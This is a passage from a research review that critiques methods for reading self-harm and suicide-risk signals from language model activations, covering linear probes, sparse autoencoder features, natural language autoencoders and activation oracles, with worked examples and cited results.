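Gemma-3-4B has the best or nearly the best probes on both datasets but the lowest Cohen's d. On SH-Detection, its d of 1.18 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80, while its probe reaches 0.97. For Llama 3.2-3B, the AUROC is 0.93 based on Cohen's d and 0.97 for the probe. The mean-difference score therefore misses most of what Gemma's probe uses.

Gemma may spread the self-harm signal over many dimensions, as Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest, but another explanation also fits these numbers. The mean-difference direction can do badly even when the useful signal is concentrated in one number, if the direction also includes a number that varies widely for unrelated reasons. In the two-number example, the mean-difference direction has a gap of 5 and a standard deviation of √(0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 16), or about 3.26, so d is 1.54 and the AUROC is 0.86.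 Along the direction that logistic regression finds, d is √10, or 3.16, and the AUROC is 0.99.

Ferrando and colleagues describe outlier dimensions in the residual stream of language models, with values far larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but none above 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large activations, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of all variation at the affected layers. Gemma's raw gap of 6,767 suggests something similar. If that gap comes from the same layer as the d of 1.18, the standard deviation along Gemma's self-harm direction is about 5,700.

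Masking the largest coordinates could help decide between the explanations. Goel and colleagues do this for their refusal direction, leaving out the five coordinates with the largest average size at each layer. Gemma's d should rise sharply after masking if outliers are obscuring a compact self-harm signal, but stay low if the signal is spread thinly across many coordinates. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report no such test.

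Their values of d may also be too high. They describe held-out testing for the probes but not for the mean-difference directions. If they used the same posts to find a direction and to measure the separation along it, chance differences between the groups would inflate d. This seems to have happened with Qwen3-0.6B on X-Sensitive, where the d of 0.95 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75, compared with the probe's 0.70 on held-out posts.

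### The case for late crystallization

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that self-harm information "crystallizes" in the last 3% to 7% of a network's layers, because their probes consistently work best there across four models and two datasets. But probes at the last token can work best in late layers even if the model identifies the topic earlier.

A model could register the topic at the word "suicidal" in an early layer, and attention could copy that information to the final token many layers later. A probe that reads only the final token would not detect the information until that later layer. Even within one layer, the choice of token can change which dataset a detector classifies more accurately. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 31, accuracy was 71% on one dataset and 43% on another when the detector used the last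 token of the user's message, but 29% and 65% when it used the last token of the whole prompt. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) got better results on two of three tasks by taking maximum values over all tokens than by using the last token alone.

The way the probes were trained may also have favoured late layers. Ferrando and colleagues report that activations in many transformers grow roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros did not rescale the activations, and they penalized large weights equally at every layer. A probe needs smaller weights to get the same score from larger activations, so the penalty restricts it less in late layers. Rescaling each layer's activations before training would show how much of the rise this causes.

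In one model, Llama 3.2-3B, the mean difference separated the SH-Detection posts best at layer 14 of 28, where d peaked at 2.20, while the probe's AUROC kept rising until layer 27. The later drop in d to 2.08 is small, equivalent to a fall in AUROC from 0.94 to 0.93. This suggests that one direction separates the posts about as well halfway through the network as near the end. The later layers probably add evidence in other dimensions, which the probe, unlike the mean difference, can use.

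Studies of related properties often find earlier peaks. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) also used the last token's activations in Llama 3.2-3B, and trained probes to sort Reddit comments into six emotions and a neutral class. Accuracy was 73.6% at layer 7, 77.6% at layer 14 and 77.0% at layer 21, compared with 14% for guessing. Their probes were small neural networks and another language model supplied the labels, so the comparison with self-harm is not exact. Zhu and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in Gemma-3-27B, a model almost seven times the size of the largest in the self-harm study. Descriptions of low mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality were furthest apart at layer 21 of 62. Only 8 of the 51 descriptions concerned suicidality, so this is weak evidence about suicide in particular.

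*Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications* (2025) offers a reason for such results. The last layers specialise in predicting the next token, so middle-to-late layers often hold a better summary of the text's meaning. The best layer may also depend on how fine a distinction the label requires. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that whether a text is emotional can be read from early layers, but the particular emotion only from middle to late ones. If the same is true of self-harm, the general topic could be readable in early layers and the writer's own risk only in later ones. Neither of the two self-harm datasets labels topic and risk separately, so they can't be used to test this.

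The self-harm direction also turns from layer to layer, until the early and late directions are nearly perpendicular. As the residual stream grows, the early layers' output makes up a smaller share of it. Small turns are enough to produce this result. If each layer's direction had a cosine of 0.9 with the previous layer's, and the turns were independent, the cosine after 19 layers would be 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, which matches the lowest average in the study. That is still well above chance, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,560 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.02.

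Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros infer that a direction from an early layer would fail in a late one, but they didn't try it. Cosine similarity can be a poor guide to this. Ying and colleagues studied how well probes trained on one dataset work on another, and in the worst case the cosine between two probes explained only 6% of the variation in AUROC. The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal importance, including those in which the texts barely vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison of two directions u and v by the covariance matrix Σ of the new data:

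uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This version explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition tested. The tests compared datasets, not layers, so it is unknown how well a self-harm direction from an early layer would work in a late one.

### What a successful probe can prove

A probe with high accuracy may have found a self-harm feature that the model computed, or it may have learned to detect self-harm itself from more basic information in the activations. For example, if the activations only record which words have appeared, the probe can learn from the labels that "suicidal" and "overdose" are associated with risk, even if the model does not group those words together.

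Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to identify parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, which it kept wherever it appeared. The model had no reason to represent these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

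selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one was far better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a strong argument for simple probes, although even a linear probe can memorise many of the random tags.

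Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. The layer with the highest accuracy does not always represent the property best, and the same caution applies to the late peak for self-harm.

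*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so a lookup table can solve the task for every word in the training data. The control therefore measures how well a probe memorises vocabulary, which is only one way it might learn a task without relying on what the model has learned.

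The method also needs changes before it can apply to whole posts. Unlike words, posts don't recur in the test set, so memorising random labels for them doesn't help a probe there. Researchers who shuffle the labels normally get results close to chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), probes for ten emotions had an accuracy of 63.6% with the real labels and 10.6% with shuffled ones, where chance is 10%. Such a result makes it unlikely that information has leaked from the training texts to the test texts, but the probe may still be picking up on emotional words.

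A word-count baseline tests for that more directly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual form, which trains the same kind of classifier on how often each word occurs in the text instead of on the activations. Words that appear in fewer texts get more weight. Unless it also counts word pairs, such a classifier can't distinguish "I want to die" from the same words rearranged. If it performs as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the activations contain more than vocabulary.

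The advantage of activations over word counts varies widely by task. In *From Encoding to Generation*, word counts reached 54.6%, nine points below the probe. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) sorted texts into levels of mental state with 61.5% accuracy using activations from Qwen2.5-3B and 47.3% using words and word pairs. But *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which looked for answers that flatter the user, found that activations from Gemma-3-12B improved AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 from words alone when detecting toxic texts and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

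High accuracy can hide a probe's weaknesses. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and got accuracies above 98%. Simple classifiers based on words and short word sequences mostly exceeded 95%. The accuracy of a probe on Gemma-3-4B fell from 99.6% to 29.5% on a new set of harmful requests.

Context seems to improve the detection of suicide risk over vocabulary alone. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) found that RoBERTa, a transformer, outperformed all four word-based classifiers tested. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report neither a word-count baseline nor a shuffled-label control, so their results don't show how much of the 0.97 on SH-Detection depends on vocabulary. The rise in AUROC through the layers doesn't show this either, because the last token may simply contain information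 about more of the words in later layers.

The comparison would be most informative on texts like "I've found the dog a new home and sorted the paperwork; they'll all be fine", where no single word indicates risk. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of roughly this kind. They had a language model write texts that express suicidal thoughts indirectly, and kept 1,308 in which two annotators agreed such thoughts were present. They tested eight models, whose written answers often failed to recognise the risk, but did not examine activations.

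## Finding features without labels

Probes and mean-difference directions can find only the properties that somebody has labelled. Other methods look for recurring patterns in unlabelled activations, and people then work out what each pattern means. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network designed to undo superposition by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. More recently, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in English.

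### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights and bᵢ is a learned constant. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The language model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts only the SAE, to lower the average of this loss over a large number of activations:

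|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version. The squared error is small when the copy x̂ is close to the original. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which is small when few features are active, and λ sets its weight. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without any penalty, an SAE could reproduce its training data without separating it into features.

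Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (0.6, 0.8), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, and all constants are zero. For the activation (3, 4), the dot products are 5, −3 and −4. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so one feature is enough to reproduce the activation exactly.

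For the activation (2, 4), the encoder gives the feature (0.6, 0.8) a strength of 4.4 and the others zero, so the copy is (2.64, 3.52) and the squared error is 0.64. An exact copy needs two features: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−1, 0). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.64 + 0.1 × 4.4 = 1.08 for the one-feature copy and 0.1 × 6 = 0.60 for the exact one. With λ = 1, the losses are 5.04 and 6.00, so the one-feature copy has the lower loss even though it is less accurate.

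The penalty also makes strengths too low. With λ = 1, reducing the strength from 4.4 to 3.9 adds 0.25 to the squared error but saves 0.5 in penalty. Two popular variants avoid this by changing how features switch off. A TopK SAE, as *LangFIR* (2026) describes it, keeps only the K largest strengths. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold θᵢ for each feature. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines the rule, which in symbols is

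JumpReLU(z) = z if z ≥ θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

If the encoder's raw values are 4.4, 0.6, 0.3 and −2, ReLU keeps the three positive values. TopK with K = 1 keeps only 4.4. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps 4.4 and 0.6, both unchanged. TopK and JumpReLU can both set a weak positive value to zero, so an implicit disclosure that raises a suicide feature only slightly may get the same reading as a message unrelated to suicide.

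Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The features don't capture the rest, which may include some of the signal for a rare topic. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Few outside researchers can afford to train SAEs on this scale, so most search dictionaries that others have released. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

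### Picking out a self-harm feature

SAE features are numbered but unlabeled. To find candidate features for self-harm, researchers can run two contrasting sets of prompts through the model and rank the features by how much their average strength differs between the sets. The features they find depend on the control prompts. Comparing "The novel ends with its narrator's suicide" with the same sentence about a wedding should find features for the topic of suicide. Comparing many personal disclosures with many prompts that only mention the topic might find features for personal risk.

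Templeton and colleagues used a quicker search. They ran a prompt that named a concept, took the five features most active at the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responded to. A person then judged whether any description specifically named the concept.

Shu and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a candidate feature. Researchers can collect the texts that activate it most strongly, sometimes trimming each text to the shortest version that keeps at least half of the activation. They can also take the dot product of the feature's direction with each row of the unembedding matrix to find the words whose logits the feature directly raises. The two methods can give different results, since a feature that activates on a disclosure of self-harm might promote the opening words of a sympathetic reply. Common words can also rank highly in the second method because their unembedding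 vectors tend to be long.

Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. Researchers can test a label by checking how well it predicts where the feature is active in other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that does well on this test may still fail when the data change. A label based on the text that activates a feature most strongly may also be wrong for text that activates it weakly. Templeton and colleagues found, for example, that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

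Neuronpedia lists two labels for a feature from layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: "suicide and death", from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and "language indicating self-harm or suicide, especially first-person intent", from GPT-5. The sentence about the novel should activate the feature strongly if Gemini's label is right, but less than the disclosure does if GPT-5's is right. The words the feature promotes don't show which label is right, because they include programming terms such as "floatValue" and the Chinese word for May, all with values below 0.1. Weak, unrelated words like these are common at early layers because many later layers transform the signal before the model outputs a word.

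A label can also be badly misleading. GPT-4o-mini labelled a feature from the last layer of Gemma-2-2B "topics related to suicide and mental health crises", but Neuronpedia lists "your", "you", "yourselves" and the French "vous" as the words the feature makes most likely to come next. The feature may only predict that the text is about to address the reader, as advice for people in crisis often does. If so, a detector based on it would also flag harmless text that addresses the reader, such as cooking instructions.

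### The page for unit 12239

A better candidate is unit 12239 at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model. According to its Neuronpedia page, the unit belongs to a JumpReLU dictionary with 32,768 features, eight times the model's 4,096 dimensions. GPT-4o-mini labelled the unit "references to suicide and mental health issues".

The promoted words strongly support the first half of that label. The highest values are 0.41 for "suicide", 0.39 for "Suicide", 0.36 for "suicidal" and 0.35 for "suicides". The fragment "suic" and several versions of "su" follow, with values from 0.33 to 0.23. These fragments share only their spelling with "suicide", which suggests the direction partly encodes how the next word begins. No word in the top ten concerns mental health in general. The tokens the unit most suppresses, such as "UGIN" and ".yahoo", have values of −0.17 or closer to zero and look like noise.

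The unit is active on 0.108% of tokens, or roughly 3,400 of the about 3.1 million tokens in Neuronpedia's sample (24,576 passages of 128 tokens). The word "suicide" is much rarer than one token in 930 in ordinary text, so the unit must also respond to other tokens. These could be the rest of a passage about suicide or something unrelated. Examples would help to tell which, but the page lists no activating texts.

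The page doesn't show whether unit 12239 would respond to "I have written the letters and I don't want to be here any more". Promoted words describe a feature's effect on the output, and a unit that predicts the word "suicide" might be most active in news reports and statistics. Some other features clearly concern suicide as a subject of news and statistics. Neuronpedia has one from Gemma-2B whose label includes "societal issues" and "suicide rates". Running the four example sentences through the model would be a quick first check on unit 12239.

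This unit closely resembles one at layer 16, one layer earlier. According to Neuronpedia, the layer 16 unit promotes almost the same words and is active on 0.107% of tokens. GPT-4o-mini labelled it "references to suicide and self-harm". Since the residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next, the two units probably track the same signal, and the difference in labels probably comes from the labeller.

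### A search that found no mania

*pSAE-chiatry*, a 2024 study, used SAEs and psychiatric expertise to search 25 layers of Gemma-2-2B for features related to mental health. It reports 29 features for suicide and 42 for sadness, but none for mania or paranoia. The suicide features average just over one per layer, so many of them may be the same signal at successive layers, like the twin features in Llama.

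The study also found that a suicide feature activated more strongly on prompts about suicide than on prompts about homicide. This comparison is a useful control because a feature for death or violence in general should respond to both. But it doesn't test whether the feature can distinguish a person at risk from a novel about suicide, and a feature for the word "suicide" would produce the same result.

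The author took the missing features as a sign of critical gaps in the model's ability to handle complex psychiatric symptoms, but the gaps could also be in the dictionary of features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest SAE. The model can also represent a concept without a dedicated feature, by combining several others. In their example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

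Templeton and colleagues also checked which elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features. An SAE was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reached about one divided by the SAE's number of live features. Their largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so the threshold was around one mention in 12 million tokens.

The same rule is only a rough guide for a different model. One of the Gemma Scope dictionary sizes for Gemma-2-2B is 16,384 features, which gives a threshold of about 61 mentions per million tokens. The Llama unit is active on 0.108% of tokens, or 1,080 per million, so if that rate is a fair guide, suicide as a topic is well above the threshold. Mania and paranoia are probably too rare to reach it. Dictionary size could therefore explain the pattern even if Gemma-2-2B represents all of these conditions.

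Other features on Neuronpedia fit this explanation. In one dictionary of 16,384 features, a feature promotes "paranoia" and "paranoid" alongside "obsessive", "picky" and "fussy". A dictionary of 131,072 features for the much larger Gemma-2-27B has a feature devoted to paranoia, whose top words are "paranoid", "paranoia" and "delusions". The larger dictionary for layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B has a feature that Neuronpedia labels as references to bipolar disorder, the illness in which mania occurs. The dictionaries come from different models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of dictionary size.

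Adding labels to SAE training gives more direct evidence. In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reserved the first twelve features of an SAE for symptoms of depression and mania, including self-harm, manic mood and grandiosity. They averaged the activations over each sentence and added a loss term that trained these features to classify the symptoms. In models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, each feature's strength rose with the intensity of its symptom in the text. The activations of several models therefore contain information about mania, but the study did not cover Gemma-2-2B or paranoia.

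The missing features are better evidence that the dictionary is limited than that the model lacks the concepts. A linear probe trained on texts about mania could test this in Gemma-2-2B itself. Researchers could also repeat the search with newer dictionaries, since Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page lists several released in 2025.

### Topics inside a suicide-risk classifier

An SAE can also help examine a model built to detect risk. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman trained two versions of a classifier based on ALBERT, a small transformer. They trained one on real Reddit posts, with a suicide-risk rating for each user, and the other on 30% of that data plus posts about suicide that ChatGPT wrote to cover neglected topics such as immigration and racism. The SAE decomposed the last layer's 768-dimensional activations into 4,096 features.

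The team measured how clearly each classifier represented a topic by averaging the feature strengths separately for posts on that topic and for ordinary Reddit posts. They then calculated the cosine distance between the two averages, which is one minus their cosine similarity. A distance of 0 means both groups activate the same features in the same proportions on average.

| Topic | Trained on real posts | Trained on augmented posts |
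|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Anxiety | 0.049 | 0.268 |
| Racism | 0.024 | 0.239 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Education | 0.077 | 0.125 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The distance rose for 11 of the 13 topics. Ghanadian and her co-authors conclude that the added posts gave the classifier clearer representations of topics that the real data covered poorly. They suggest that hopelessness's overlap with other risk factors limits how distinct it can become.

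The topic posts were synthetic and the ordinary posts were real, which seriously weakens the comparison. The distance may partly measure the difference between ChatGPT's writing and Reddit users' writing. The augmented classifier had also trained on ChatGPT's posts about suicide, and may have learned to treat their style as a sign of risk. That would increase the distance for every topic without improving how the classifier represents any of them. Style can't explain all the results, since the distances within one classifier vary widely and two of them fell. Comparing each topic with synthetic posts on neutral subjects would largely remove the problem.

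The paper also describes combining the tokens in a post by taking each feature's maximum in one passage and its average in another, and the choice could change the distances. Either way, distance from ordinary posts measures how distinct a topic is, not how well the classifier recognises suicide risk among people who write about it.

### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

The features in a dictionary depend partly on its size. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. A suicide feature might similarly split into features for news reports, crisis helplines, fiction and first-person statements. The first-person feature could be more useful for detecting risk than a general suicide feature, but a detector based on one narrow feature may miss the rest of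 the topic. Splitting also means that a count such as 29 suicide features partly reflects the dictionary's size.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents the topic of suicide with a unit vector p, and adds a perpendicular unit vector c when the writer discloses their own suicidal thoughts. A mention of the topic has activation p, and a disclosure has activation p + c. The obvious dictionary has one feature for p and one for c. Both are active at strength 1 on a disclosure, so the penalty is 2λ.

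The SAE can do better by giving the disclosure feature the combined direction p + c, which has length √2, and leaving the topic feature silent on disclosures. The copy is still perfect, but the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Partial versions also pay off. If the disclosure feature takes over a share δ of the topic direction, the penalty on a disclosure is

λ[(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)]

which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the sparsity penalty rewards absorption in this way whenever one feature occurs only together with a more general one.

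The resulting topic feature would be active on the novel, on statistics and on news reports, so it would be labeled "suicide". But it would be inactive on disclosures, the messages that matter most. Its top-activating texts would not show this, because they include only cases where the feature was active. Finding the gap requires collecting disclosures independently and measuring how many of them activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues report that this kind of sensitivity was harder to measure than whether active features matched their descriptions.

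Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, uses Matryoshka training, which the company says fixed certain flaws in the first release. The method requires smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one to reconstruct activations on their own. This makes general features less likely to stay inactive on inputs that more specific features also cover.

Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Training starts from random numbers, and different sets of features can give almost the same loss, so a second run on the same activations may divide a topic differently. Even a feature that reappears will have a different number. The mean-difference method avoids this problem because it always gives the same direction for the same texts. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a training method intended to make SAE features more stable. Until such methods are routine,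 it is sensible to train several dictionaries and rely only on suicide features whose directions closely match across runs.

### Putting an activation into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in English rather than as entries in a numbered dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from those passages alone. Training reduces the squared difference between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ.

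With both vectors scaled to length one, the squared difference is

|h − ĥ|² = 2(1 − cosine similarity)

so training in effect rewards text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation's direction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the objective directly in terms of cosine similarity. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, in which better reconstructions earn higher rewards.

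This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step alone, the reconstructor accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in activations, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

One example involves suicide and self-harm, although the team used it to study language. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Nobody had thought to ask about Russian, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned it well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The team suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

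Another test shows that an NLA can extract information missing from a model's answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an NLA has less to add.

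The main danger with NLAs is that they make false claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate substantial, and further training on reconstruction didn't reduce it. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. For a message about suicide, an NLA's description of the subject is therefore fairly credible, but its description of a plan or a date is much less so, and those details matter most for judging severity.

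Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training, but some later fell even as reconstruction kept improving. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

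An activation oracle answers questions instead of writing an open description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several models on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions a model had received, some asked for a yes-or-no classification, and others asked for the words before or after an activation. To pose a question, they add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

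h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

This scales v to the same length as h, so activations from different layers are equally strong when they enter the oracle.

The oracles did well on some hard tests. In one, researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles often guess wrongly, and that they answer even when they have little basis for it. Asking for a confidence level doesn't help much. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which the confidence that language models stated in writing gave almost no information about whether their answers were right, and it reports the same problem in its own tests of oracles. It also cites a study of released oracles in which about half of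 the free-text answers were too generic to check.

The wording of a question can also bias an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording questions changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles gave made-up explanations based on cues in the question. Asking an oracle "Is this user suicidal?" introduces the idea of suicide. An NLA is not asked about suicide, so if it mentions it, that is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer.

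Neither method fully solves the problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original words from the activation and bases its answer on them. Given the activation for "I've found the dog a new home and sorted the paperwork; they'll all be fine", an oracle might recover most of the sentence and infer the risk from it, even if the original model had not. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional people and then gave them only a person's name, so the facts were in the models' weights but not in the text. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training. This test can't be used for suicidal messages, because the evidence of risk is in the text itself.

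## Measuring how strongly a topic is active

Once researchers have a direction, a probe or an SAE feature for self-harm, they can measure how strongly it activates on any token. This measurement has no natural unit, so a reading of 5 may be very high for one feature and ordinary for another. The score for a whole message also depends on how researchers combine its token readings.

### What the number is

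For a direction v, the strength is the projection a · v. For a linear probe, it is w · a + b. This is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of risk to the probability of no risk. For an SAE feature, it is the encoder's output, which can't be negative.

In the earlier example with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 2) has a projection of 2.8 and log-odds of 0.5. An SAE feature with the probe's weights and constant would also have a value of 0.5. For the activation (1, −1), the projection is −0.2, the log-odds are −2.5 and the SAE feature's value is 0. An SAE value of zero means the feature is off, and log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%. A projection of zero means the activation is at right angles to the direction, but the average projection for ordinary text may be well above or below zero.

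Raw readings from different models can differ greatly in scale. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros measured a gap of 3.1 in one model and 6,767 in another. Two features in the same SAE may also differ in scale, because doubling a feature's strength and halving the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Strengths are therefore comparable only if all the directions have the same length. A probe's log-odds depend on how it was trained. A heavier penalty on large weights moves them towards zero, and a larger share of risk texts in the training data raises them.

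Even within one model, the same axis can measure pleasantness at one layer and something else a few layers later. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotions from two open models and compared the main axis of variation among them with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In Gemma-4-E4B, with one of two sets of stories, the correlation reached about 0.8 in the first half of the network and fell to near zero by layer 18 of 42. In Apertus-8B, it was near zero until about layer 17 and above 0.6 by layer 21.

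Cosine similarity removes the effect of an activation's length, but the resulting score can still be hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues scored texts by their cosine with a depression direction in Gemma-3-27B, and all the scores fell between about 0.18 and 0.25. The median was 0.229 for descriptions of depression and 0.218 for descriptions of happy moments. The happy moment with the highest depression score was about a sore throat getting better. A description of depression scored higher than a happy moment 79% of the time, but the ranges overlapped so much that Zhu and colleagues consider the score unreliable for a single text.

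### Putting readings on a common scale

The usual remedy is to compare a reading with those from ordinary text. If s is the reading, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation on a neutral baseline, the standardised score is

z = (s − μ₀) / σ₀

Suppose ordinary text averages 1.2 on a direction, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A reading of 2.8 is then 2 standard deviations above average. In a second model with an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 3,000, the equivalent reading is 11,000. Goel and colleagues also use standard deviations to measure changes. They take the refusal reading for each suicidal disclosure with and without clinicians' guidance in the prompt, and divide the difference by the standard deviation of the readings without guidance.

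The choice of baseline matters, especially for distress. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) built directions for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B and compared each direction's readings on stories about its emotion with its readings on 47,274 ordinary documents. The median gap was 2.08 standard deviations of the readings on ordinary text. It was above 3.8 for "playful" and "sleepy" but below 1.2 for "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt". Hollowell suggests this is probably because generic language of distress is common in ordinary text. By the same logic, a message would probably get a lower z against a baseline of conversations from a mental health app than against one of web pages.

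Standard deviations work poorly for measuring the strength of SAE features, because these features are zero on nearly every token. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, always at strength 5, its mean is 0.005 and its standard deviation is about 0.16. A strength of 5 is then nearly 32 standard deviations above the mean, and even a strength of 1 is more than 6 above. Percentiles have a similar problem, because any activity puts a token in the top 0.1%. Dividing by the feature's maximum separates weak activity from strong, so a strength of 1 becomes 20% if the maximum is 5. But the maximum comes from a single token, and it may be higher in a larger sample of text.

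The sample used for scaling also limits which activations can be meaningfully compared. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) coloured tokens in Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations by activation, setting 1 to the 99th percentile of activation size within the same conversation. This shows where an emotion peaks, but a calm conversation can look as vivid as a frantic one. To compare conversations, they instead used means and standard deviations from more than 6,000 transcripts.

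### From tokens to a whole message

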